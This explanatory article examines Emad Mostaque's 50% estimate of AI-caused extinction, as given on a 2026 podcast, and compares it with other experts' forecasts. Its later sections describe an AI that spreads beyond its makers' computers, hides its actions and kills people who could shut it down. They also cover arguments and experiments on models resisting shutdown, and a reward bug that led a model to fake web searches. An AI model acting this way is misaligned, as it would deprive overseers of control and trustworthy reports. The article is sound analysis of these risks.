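# Emad Mostaque's 50% P(doom) and his 1,000-day warning

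## Who is Emad Mostaque, and what did he say in April 2026?

Emad Mostaque is a British-Bangladeshi entrepreneur and former hedge fund manager. He co-founded Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, led it until March 2024, and now runs a start-up called Intelligent Internet. On 21 April 2026 he appeared on *Doom Debates!*, a podcast about the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will end the human species. Its host, the software engineer Liron Shapira, likes to ask guests for their "P(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Speakers differ on which event they mean and over what period.

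The episode runs for an hour and 43 minutes, and the podcast directory Play Podcasts confirms its date. In the show notes to *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, Shapira promises to explain the 50% figure and why people have under 1,000 days to "get our act together". He also presents Intelligent Internet as "a countervailing force against doom of all kinds".

In the recording, Mostaque himself gave only the 50% figure. "My P(Doom) is fifty percent," he answered about ten minutes in. Fifty minutes later Shapira asked whether he meant a 50% chance that "everybody dies", and Mostaque said yes. Shapira supplied the thousand-day figure, telling listeners in his introduction that Mostaque sees "less than one thousand days to steer our economy". After more than an hour he raised it again as a number that Mostaque had "thrown around" elsewhere, this time applying it to an "economic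 singularity". Mostaque neither repeated the figure nor objected to it, but he had given the estimate himself in August 2025. The idea of a counterweight also came from Mostaque, who said that nothing at present pushes back against dangerous AI and that he had decided to build something that would.

The interview is a good record of what Mostaque thinks, but Shapira, whose own P(doom) is also 50%, tested those views fairly gently. He played devil's advocate at several points and pressed Mostaque on whether the company's plan could work, but he never asked why the number should be 50 and not 20 or 80. When Shapira remarked how much the two of them agreed, Mostaque used the phrase "confirmation bias".

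### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Mostaque applies a looser test, roughly whether you could tell the AI from a remote colleague, and he expects AI to overtake people within a year or two in any job done entirely through a keyboard and screen. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything, including achieving its goals in the world. In a long discussion of this with Shapira during the interview, Mostaque could make no sense of a machine with "a thousand IQ", but he agreed that AIs will eventually defeat any group of humans who want something different, and "to a vast degree". How bad that would be depends on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

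Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion, is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

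### From hedge funds to Stability AI

Mostaque grew up in Bangladesh and Britain, studied at Oxford and went into hedge funds. He told Shapira that he turned to AI about fifteen years ago, after his son was diagnosed with severe autism. He assembled a team that used the language tools of the time to sift the research and look for existing drugs that might help. He then went back to finance until 2020, when he started Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19, which aimed to use AI to organise what scientists knew about the disease. He said several AI labs promised the project their models but almost none delivered, some citing safety and others commercial reasons. He concluded that powerful models need an open equivalent, which he says led to Stability AI.

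*Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) dates the company's founding to 2019, before the pandemic, and mentions that Mostaque had previously worked on crypto projects as well as in hedge funds. The COVID-19 project may therefore explain why Stability AI took up open models, but probably not why the company was founded.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture, in August 2022. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), which draws on 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents, reports that within weeks two prominent investment firms, Coatue and Lightspeed, led a funding round of $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Smaller investors had shortly before valued the company at $100 million, and the median technology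 start-up at that stage is worth about $12 million. On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote to his board that he wanted to release a small language model for home computers "before Stability or someone else does". The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage in full on his blog (Willison, 2026). Mostaque therefore helped to bring about the spread of downloadable AI that he now talks about.

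### Disputes over his record

On 4 June 2023 Forbes published an investigation, based on interviews with more than 30 people, that accused Mostaque of exaggerating his own record and his company's. He replied on his blog the same day. PetaPixel's *'So Many Things Don't Add Up'* (2023) presents the accusations alongside his responses.

The most important dispute is over the origins of Stable Diffusion. Researchers at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and at Heidelberg University wrote the original program, then called Latent Diffusion, and Stability AI later offered them a supercomputer. Björn Ommer, the professor who led the research, told Forbes that the company "jumped on this wagon only later on" and then rewrote the history through its press department. Mostaque replied that Stability AI had repeatedly called itself a collaborator, alongside the Munich group and a company named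 Runway. Both accounts are consistent with the academics having invented the method and Stability AI having supplied compute and publicity. The two men disagree about how clearly Mostaque said so at the time, and PetaPixel notes that early press releases left out the program's origins.

Forbes reported that Mostaque had boasted of an 80% discount from Amazon, whose cloud service rented Stability AI its computers, but that a company spokesperson denied any special deal. It also reported that Amazon had threatened to cut off access over millions in unpaid bills. Mostaque described a "strategic business alliance" and some payment timing issues, which he said were all resolved by August. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company cleared its backlog only once Coatue and Lightspeed stepped in. Their deal closed on 19 September, so the two accounts differ by some weeks on when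 the bills were paid.

His investor presentations also listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners. Three of the four told Forbes that they had no record of a partnership, and UNESCO knew only of an early COVID-19 data initiative. PetaPixel found that his blog post did not address this, though he has attributed such links to the COVID-19 project, which he again described to Shapira as "backed by the UN". Forbes's objection that he claimed a master's from Oxford without holding one looks weaker, because Oxford grants that title to its graduates without further study. Mostaque said he had skipped his graduation and was paying £60 to get the certificates by post.

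Some of the disputes went to court. Cyrus Hodes, who co-founded Stability AI, alleges that Mostaque deceived him into selling a 15% stake for $100, three months before the company reached its $1 billion valuation, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100*. Mostaque and the company dispute this, and the parties were still filing briefs in Delaware in April 2024, according to Lexis Legal News' *Cyrus Hodes v. Mohammad Amad Mostaque, et al*. Hodes's complaint is only one side's account, so a judge's criticism of Mostaque in a separate case carries more weight. In December 2023 the High Court in London refused an application in Getty's copyright case against Stability AI, and the judge cited "unanswered questions and inconsistencies" in Mostaque's evidence. His sworn statements appeared to contradict what he had told the media about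 how Stable Diffusion came about, according to PPC Land's *High court rules Stable Diffusion training does not infringe copyright*. The judge made the remark at a preliminary stage and did not find that Mostaque had lied.

Whether AI is dangerous does not depend on Mostaque's record, but that record is a reason to be careful with claims supported only by his word. The April interview includes several such claims. For instance, he told Shapira that "dozens of nations" had already lined up for his company's policy software.

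### Why he left Stability AI

Stability AI announced late on 22 March 2024 that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and from the board "to pursue decentralized AI". He said at the time that his shares gave him too much power over the company, and called for "more transparent and distributed governance in AI", according to The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI*. He also told Mathews and Garfinkle that he resigned because being a chief executive is hard and others were better suited to growing a business.

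The press gave a different account. Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on the board, had decided by the end of January 2023 that the company needed a new chief executive, according to a person familiar with the matter. Later that year Lightspeed told the company's leaders that it was surprised by their cash position and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions. Both firms gave up their places in the boardroom, and on 24 October Coatue sent a letter demanding that Mostaque step down and that the company negotiate a sale. Senior staff were also leaving. Another investor, Joseph Jacks, sided with Mostaque and called the campaign an attempt to throw a founder out of his own company.

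Coatue could not remove him. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that he held a majority of the votes and that no mechanism existed to dismiss him. He probably did choose to resign, but after more than a year of pressure, at a company that was short of money and losing its best people. The official announcement mentions none of these circumstances.

In April 2026 he gave Shapira a further reason for leaving. Asked when he had arrived at 50%, he said it was a couple of years earlier, and that this was why he had left. He also partly agreed with Shapira's suggestion that image generation was becoming a commodity. Extinction does not come up in the remarks that Stability AI, The Decoder, and Mathews and Garfinkle printed in March 2024. He had shown concern before then by signing the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction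 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But his tone in public was milder while he ran the company. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. 'controls humanity' in the worst-case scenario*, reported that he hoped AI would find people "a bit boring", and that in the worst case it "basically controls humanity", which falls short of extinction. He may have held back while he had a company to sell, or his view may have darkened later. He also gave even odds in another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, which advertises "50-50 survival odds".

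### His interest in the matter

Mostaque promotes a book and a company meant to address the danger he describes. When Shapira asked at the end where listeners should go next, Mostaque named the book, *The Last Economy*, and then the website of his company, Intelligent Internet. He gives the book away online and sells it on Amazon. The company builds open AI systems for citizens and governments, and its plans include a cryptocurrency. He said announcements were coming about how people could own a share in AI for their own community. Mostaque stands to gain if his audience believes the threat is large, time is short and his product would help.

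However, he told Shapira that even if everyone adopted his plan, he would find it hard to put the chance of doom below 30 or 40%. Someone who only wanted to sell the plan would have given a lower number. He had also signed both warnings in 2023, when his business was releasing AI models and a pause might have hurt it. His commercial interest is a reason to seek independent evidence, especially about what Intelligent Internet can do, but a weaker reason to doubt his sincerity.

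### The estimate and the deadline

Mostaque estimates a 50% chance that AI kills everyone, but he named no year by which humanity will be either dead or out of danger. He expects "takeoff", a rapid climb in what AI can do, to begin within the next few years. The thousand days are a period for economic decisions about how people will earn a living and where money will flow once machines do most of the paid mental work.

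Mostaque treats the two claims as separate. Shapira asked why a man who gives extinction even odds would spend his time on economics. Mostaque answered, in part, that in the other half of cases people survive but lose their jobs and much of what gave their lives meaning. On that view, the thousand days could end in mass unemployment without anyone dying. Governments could also handle the economic change well and still lose control of a superintelligence ten years later. The short summary that opens the show notes puts both numbers in one sentence that does not mention the economy, so a reader could easily take the thousand days for the time left to prevent extinction. Mostaque did not say that in the interview.

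## What does a 50% P(doom) mean, and how does it compare with other estimates?

Shapira likes to ask his guests for their P(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have been the first to write the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum where members of the so-called rationalist community discuss reasoning, ethics and AI. In mathematical notation, P stands for the probability of whatever follows in brackets. Mostly LessWrong readers and some AI researchers used the term until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, began to warn publicly about the risks of AI. By December the New York Times was calling P(doom) a "morbid new statistic" sweeping Silicon Valley.

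P(doom) still has no fixed meaning. In January 2024 Isaac King asked LessWrong readers to stop using the term, and critics complain that people who use it don't specify what counts as doom, how soon it would come or what they are assuming. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity, described some of the meanings in *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, a later debate chaired by the physicist Brian Keating on The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast. Some people mean that everyone dies. Others would count the death of 90% of the population, or a collapse of civilisation that leaves most people alive but living primitively.

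### Event, period and condition

A person's P(doom) can more than halve depending on which event it refers to. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. The Independent's headline the following week mentioned only a 50% chance of "doom".

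Estimates also depend on whether they assume that someone will build superintelligence. In the debate, Yampolskiy said that the physicist Max Tegmark has a high number if the world builds it and a much lower one if it never does. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026, but only if someone creates superintelligence. Someone who accepts that estimate but doubts that anyone will create it would have a lower overall figure.

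Mostaque uses "doom" to mean that everybody dies. In the later debate he likewise described P(doom) as shorthand for how worried he is that AI will wipe out humanity. This definition is stricter than the one many people use. In 2023, Mollman reported that Mostaque's worst case was an AI that "basically controls humanity". That would be a takeover by Christiano's standard, but it would not count towards Mostaque's 50%.

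Mostaque attached no condition to the 50% figure. Making it conditional on superintelligence being built would barely change it, because he expects superintelligence anyway. He told Shapira it was inevitable that superintelligent systems would gather social, political and financial power, because he could not see how people would resist them.

In the April interview, Mostaque did not give a time frame for his 50% estimate. He had not given one when he wrote "My P(doom) is 50%" on X on 4 December 2024, and he did not give one when Keating asked him for his number.

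### Why the period matters

If we assume for simplicity that the yearly risk is a constant r, humanity's chance of getting through T years is (1 − r)^T. A P(doom) of 50% makes that chance one half, so r = 1 − 0.5^(1/T). The yearly risk is then about 22% if the 50% covers 1,000 days (2.74 years), 6.7% if it covers ten years, and 0.7% if it covers a century.

A 50% risk of extinction spread evenly over a century is about 0.7% a year. At that rate, humanity has a 57% chance of lasting the 80 years that a baby born today might expect to live, and governments have time to negotiate treaties and pay for research. Mistaking the thousand days for the time left before extinction gives an annual risk of 22%, some thirty times as high. If the risk stayed there, humanity would have about an 8% chance of lasting a decade.

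A constant yearly risk is only a simplifying assumption, though. Mostaque expects the danger to end, either because AI has killed everyone or because people have survived it and reached abundance. The risk would then be low before superintelligence exists, high for some years around its arrival and low again afterwards. Besides his expectation of an early takeoff, the April interview contains one hint about the timing. When Shapira asked about AI that far exceeds the human brain, Mostaque said it was probably five to ten years away. For illustration, if the whole 50% fell between 2031 and 2036, the yearly risk would be about 13% in those five years and close to nothing today. He may have something like this in mind, but he has not said so, and without a date nobody can tell when the danger he describes will have passed.

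### Can it, and will it?

During the interview, Shapira split the question into whether people will build an AI that can kill everybody and, if they do, whether it will. P(doom) is then the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second, given the first. Mostaque called the first definite, which makes its probability practically 1, so his 50% P(doom) implies a probability of about 50% for the second.

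A split like this helps when a person estimates each part separately. Bengio did something similar in July 2023. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. From these and other considerations, he estimated about a 20% chance of catastrophe. You can argue with either of his inputs. Shapira instead started with the 50% total, noted that "can" was certain and suggested that "will" must therefore be 50%. Mostaque agreed. Because the 50% for "will" was derived from the total, it doesn't support the total.

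Mostaque did offer a reason to take "will" seriously. He said that systems pursue the goals people set them, with results nobody wanted. His example was YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which he said maximised watch time and so ended up promoting extremist material, including Islamic State's, although nobody at the company wanted to help terrorists. This is a reason to reject an estimate near zero, but not a reason to choose 50% over 20% or 80%.

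He seems to have arrived at 50% differently. When Shapira asked him to explain the number, he said the outcomes were "very binary", and he told Keating that he was at 50% because it was a coin toss. This resembles philosophers' principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. A well-known problem with the principle is that the answer depends on how you count the possibilities. For example, counting only winning and losing would give a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning.

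Near the end of the April interview, Mostaque said the future would be either doom or utopia and that he did not think there was "much in between". But his book describes three futures, including two bad ones that people survive. Adding extinction makes four, and the same reasoning, which treats each outcome as equally likely, would give a 25% chance of doom. He also expects mass unemployment if people survive, which is neither doom nor utopia.

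He may mean that the middle states do not last. He remarked that once things start to degrade they keep degrading, so a society with mass unemployment might slide into extinction or recover, but not stay where it was. This is coherent as a claim about the very long run, but it pushes the outcome further into the future. He also gave no argument that every bad state must end in one of the two extremes, and human societies have stayed poor or unfree for centuries.

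Mostaque has not publicly changed his estimate since December 2024, although AI has changed a great deal. In the debate with Yampolskiy, he said a new open-weight model from the Chinese Qwen series had arrived sooner than he expected, but he was still at 50%. Good news may have offset this, but he did not mention any. He said he would "maybe" lower his P(doom) if a model came out that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator could not break. Pliny gets around the safeguards of each new model within hours.

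### Do such numbers mean anything?

Keating thinks P(doom) is poorly defined and "almost nonsensical" because it has no basis in measure theory, the branch of mathematics that assigns sizes, and hence probabilities, to clearly defined sets of outcomes. He likened P(doom) to the Drake equation, which estimates how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form and the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Astronomers can measure some of these factors but only guess at others, so the estimates range from almost zero to enormous numbers. Keating teaches the equation as a summary of our ignorance, and he complained that nobody ever works out the margin of error.

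Mostaque could answer part of this objection by adding a date, because "AI has killed everyone by 2100" is a clearly defined event that can be given a probability. The complaint about margins of error is harder to answer. If the probability could reasonably lie anywhere between 5% and 95%, a bare 50% leaves out most of what a listener needs to know. Some researchers do publish a range. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave 10 to 90% in 2023.

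Yampolskiy replied to Keating that he would enter zero for several of the factors, because people cannot predict, explain or control these systems. But if nobody can predict what the systems will do, it is hard to see how he can be almost certain that they will kill everyone. He would need a separate argument to show that nearly every uncontrolled outcome is fatal.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, is blunter than Keating, calling P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation data, but AI has never caused an extinction, so she argues there is no data from which to calculate the odds. She also thinks averaging experts' estimates doesn't help, since it only turns many baseless numbers into one. Her essay inadvertently shows how easily an estimate's time frame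 can get lost. She quotes an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as covering the next decade, but a few lines later restates it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

Defenders of such estimates reply that a probability need not be a frequency. On the subjective view, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, your probability for an event is the odds at which you would bet on it. People act on one-off events all the time, such as whether a war will break out, and giving a number at least shows others what you mean by "possible". Nobody would be left to collect on a bet after extinction, so the optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist pays back more later if people are still here. Leaving interest aside, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to take $100 today and return up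 to $200 in ten years. Mostaque's 50% has no date attached, so it isn't enough to determine whether he should take such a bet.

The betting view explains what a number means but not why anyone should trust it. We trust a forecaster's 70% because about seven in ten of the things she gave 70% in the past came true. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction. According to a large survey of AI scientists that Shendruk quotes, even subject experts often forecast poorly, and the survey's own respondents showed signs of doing so. A person's record on nearer questions is some guide, and Mostaque will in time have one, because his predictions about jobs have dates attached.

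Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. Keating made a similar point about nuclear weapons, suggesting that anyone who knew eighty years ago what was coming would have put P(doom) near 100%, yet humanity has survived. Yampolskiy answered that the world had come very close to nuclear war at least twice and had been lucky. Survival so far also cannot show that the danger is small, because nobody could ever look back on a past in which humanity died out, although this does not raise the estimate for AI.

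When Keating raised this problem on the INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, Mostaque largely conceded it, calling P(doom) a "conversation starter" and agreeing that there is no real way to quantify such things. He still found it alarming that most people who give a number are above 10%. These positions are compatible, because any risk that isn't tiny is enough to justify public debate or safety research, whether it is 5% or 50%. Finer distinctions, however, require a real estimate. In April he said his own plan might lower the figure to 30 or 40%, but a change of that size means little if the 50% is only meant to get people talking.

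Other critics object that such talk distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. In September 2026 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, all urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing at the time. Shendruk likewise points to a public database of more than 1,600 incidents in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did, from fraud with faked videos to a driverless car that struck a child. These are good reasons not to focus only on extinction. But we can infer little about the size of a risk from an executive's motive for mentioning it, and the charge of distraction fits Mostaque poorly, since he spent much of the April interview on unemployment.

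It is less clear how widely the public shares the fear. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, recalls that the audience at a technology critic's book talk laughed when he asked why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres seem so disconnected. He believes very few people outside a small circle take the warnings seriously, and he partly blames the flat, clinical tone in which researchers mention the death of everyone. One audience's laughter is weak evidence about public opinion, and the subject had by then reached the general news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained "doom" to readers that September as a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe, from terrorists using AI to systems that escape human control.

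### Other people's estimates

Hubinger's estimate is the easiest to compare with Mostaque's because he means the same event and gives a time period. In September 2026 he wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The post made headlines, including Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, but that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. The higher number comes from his own reasoning, while the lower one, which he has elsewhere given as 10 to 20%, allows for disagreement from other well-informed people. Mostaque did not say which kind of estimate his 50% is. It is probably his unadjusted impression, since he mentioned in April that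 most people in AI give lower figures and did not adjust his own.

Bensinger and his colleagues, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that campaigns against building superintelligence, don't give a percentage. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.9% within the next hundred years. In 2024, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, put the chance below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Yampolskiy's number is almost ten thousand times LeCun's, which at least supports Keating's comparison with the Drake equation.

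Two estimates from November 2026 concern the very near future and cover more than extinction. Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own when people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and the headline of *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) came from that remark.

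A week later, Christiano said that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is the interview in which he said this. He also gave a one in three chance there that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. If a takeover that soon would require such a system, the two figures imply roughly a three in ten chance that the system takes over once it exists, though the assumptions behind them differ slightly. Still, Christiano gives separate numbers for the arrival of a dangerous system and for what follows, which Mostaque has never done.

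The other November estimate comes from a post that Wennerberg attributes to the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. It gives a "maybe 20%" chance of a year in which badly aligned AI stops you from living normally. That includes being dead or enslaved, or living through a war or an epidemic that AI had started. Someone who survived such a war in hiding would count towards the 20% but not towards Mostaque's 50%.

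Surveys also include people who would never announce a P(doom). In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 169 people about threats to humanity. They included specialists in AI, specialists in other such threats, and forecasters with good track records. Shendruk reports that individual estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from zero to about 75% in nearly every group. The highest median for any group was 4.75%. A larger survey in 2023, by the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment" within a hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

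For each estimate that has a time period, the table shows the constant yearly risk it would imply. The estimates are for different events, so the last column compares urgency, not severity.

| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, 2024 to 2026 | 50% | everyone dies | none given | unknown |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | above 10% | everyone dies | ten years | above 1% |
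| Hinton's advice to governments | 10% | humanity dies out | 20 years | 0.5% |
| Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.9% | humanity dies out | 100 years | 6.7% |
| Specialists in existential risk, 2022 (median) | 4.75% | humanity dies out | to 2100 | 0.06% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 0.05% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover | three years, at full speed | 21% |
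| Christiano, November 2026 | about 10% | AI takeover | one year | 10% |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | about 20% | death, enslavement or severe disruption | one year | 20% |

If Mostaque means ten years, his yearly risk is 6.7%, the same as Yampolskiy's, and the gap between his 50% and Yampolskiy's near-certainty comes entirely from the different lengths of time they cover. If he means a century, his 50% implies only a 6.7% chance of extinction in the first ten years, which is less than Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" for the same decade. Hubinger is the more worried of the two about the next ten years if Mostaque's 50% covers more than about 66 years.

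Christiano's figures do not fit a constant annual risk. At 10% a year, the chance of a takeover within three years would be 27%, well below even odds. The gap arises partly because his estimate of even odds assumes development at full speed, and partly because he expects the danger to grow. He told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lies beyond the first year. Mostaque's talk of takeoff also suggests a rising risk.

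### Do most people in AI say 10 to 20%?

Mostaque told Shapira that "most of the AI folk" are at 10 or 20%, which he called Russian roulette odds. One loaded chamber in six is about 17%, so the comparison is fair. His claim about "most" does not fit the 2023 survey, where the median was 5%, so at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less. The mean of 14.4% is within his range, but a minority with very high answers can raise the mean that far. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the mean is 14.5%.

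Estimates from well-known people in the industry are closer to what he described, but several of them are not about extinction. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", according to Axios. Musk's 10 to 20% was for AI that "goes bad", as *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) puts it. Mostaque also referred Keating to an online list of famous people's numbers. Such a list has a selection effect, because people who find the question silly seldom announce a number. Later in the April interview, he made the narrower, more believable claim that most people he talks to give Russian roulette odds.

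The estimate Mostaque attributes to his colleagues may also be more accurate now than it would have been in 2023. The survey is three years old, and researchers' typical answer could well have risen since. Christiano said in Toronto that the past three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who follow the field closely. Even so, Mostaque's own figure is 2.5 to 5 times the one he attributes to his colleagues, and he did not explain to Shapira what he thinks they have missed.

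## How does Mostaque think AI could kill everyone?

Mostaque did at least tell Shapira how he expects it to happen. When Shapira asked for his "mainline doom scenario", he described a capable AI that can spread and that wipes out humanity because it sees no other way to keep a second AI from appearing. He added details over the next few minutes, and together they form a chain of four steps:

1. A company builds an AI for some ordinary purpose, and the AI becomes able to spread to computers that the company does not control.
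2. The AI acts to keep itself in existence, for instance by hiding what it does and making backups.
3. It sees other AIs as a threat, so it switches off those that exist and wants to prevent new ones.
4. It removes humans, because they could build a rival or shut it down.

Mostaque was inconsistent about who the AI would kill. He first described it killing all humans, but a minute or so later he said it would get rid of "any smart human that might want to shut me down". The second version could leave billions of people alive, which would not be doom by his own definition.

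Mostaque was not very serious about the means either. He suggested a sound wave that blows up everyone's heads, as in the film *Mars Attacks!*, and "a billion robots and a bad firmware upgrade", which he called tongue-in-cheek. The robot scenario is different because a faulty update could kill people without any AI deciding to. A billion robots are also some way off. He thinks factories might make 100 million a year within a few years, and at that rate a billion would take ten years.

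### Competence instead of genius

Mostaque thinks an AI with roughly human intelligence could kill everyone if it were completely consistent, whereas Shapira imagines a machine with "a thousand IQ". Even brilliant people are at their best for only a small part of the week, but an AI does not get tired or moody, and it can run as thousands of copies. It could also get people to do whatever it cannot do itself, so in his view it "just needs to be really competent and really persuasive". He argued that the Nazis got as far as they did by working like a machine, not by being smarter than everyone else.

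In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or the model. When the model knew a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. But these were short online debates about ordinary political questions, and winning them is much easier than taking over a government.

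An AI that acts by persuading people depends on them. Nazi Germany needed millions of soldiers, workers and clerks, and few of them would have joined a movement that openly planned to kill everyone, including them. An AI could hide its aim, but it would still need its helpers until machines could replace them. Persuasion therefore better explains how an AI might gain power than how it might kill everyone.

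Mostaque also calls corporations "slow, dumb AIs". He says their founders don't want anything terrible, but the company pursues whatever it measures, as in his YouTube example. Shapira dislikes the comparison and said that bonobos could point out how strong a coalition of bonobos is and still have no idea what a human can do. Mostaque answered that he was not talking about strength in numbers, but about how a company follows its own algorithm and the people in it become cogs.

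The comparison shows that an organisation can pursue a goal that none of its members holds. It is less helpful for explaining extinction, because a company needs people as staff and customers. Governments can also restrain companies, though Mostaque expects AIs to get around this by hiding behind organisations.

### Would an AI try to survive?

Elon Musk has said he wants his company's AI, Grok, to be "maximally truth-seeking". Mostaque told Shapira that for such a machine "it is logical that I should never be turned off", since it can't look for truth once it is off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals share many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Whether an AI's goal is to cure cancer or to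 make paper clips, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, has plenty of money and computers, and keeps the same goal. It can therefore have a reason to avoid being turned off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

A simple calculation shows why this might hold for most goals. Suppose a machine can either let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among n others. If we assign each outcome a value at random, being switched off has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best. That chance is 10% with nine alternatives and 1% with 99. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

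The calculation assumes that the machine's goals are random and that it always picks the best option. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train a model to accept being switched off. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also found the argument weaker than Bostrom had claimed. *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) showed that rational agents with random goals would tend to protect those goals and keep their options open, but found no general tendency towards self-preservation. Staying on often keeps options open, so the tendency to keep options open could still favour self-preservation in many cases. Still, Gallow concluded that his results support the expectation of catastrophe weakly at best.

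Another objection, made by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), is that animals want to survive because they evolved to, and intelligence alone doesn't produce that drive. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks clever machines will naturally fear death, as Mostaque seemed to when he said there is "maybe an inherent thing that you want to persist". It doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which requires only that an AI have a goal it can't achieve if it is switched off. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems come to have lasting goals or just finish the task they are given and stop.

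Laboratory evidence on this is mixed. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. But in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two Google DeepMind researchers, re-examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the models stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Unclear instructions probably explain some of these results but not all, since Schlatter and colleagues saw interference even after telling the model not to interfere.

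### His two anecdotes

Mostaque told Shapira two stories about strange behaviour during training. In one, OpenAI had rewarded a GPT model for doing calculations, so it kept opening a calculator to work out that one plus one is two. The real story is slightly different. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI described a bug that rewarded GPT-5.1 for using its web tool, whether or not it helped. The model learned to do sums in the browser while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking" and found that it accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. This is a good example of training that rewards the wrong thing, but it has nothing to do with survival.

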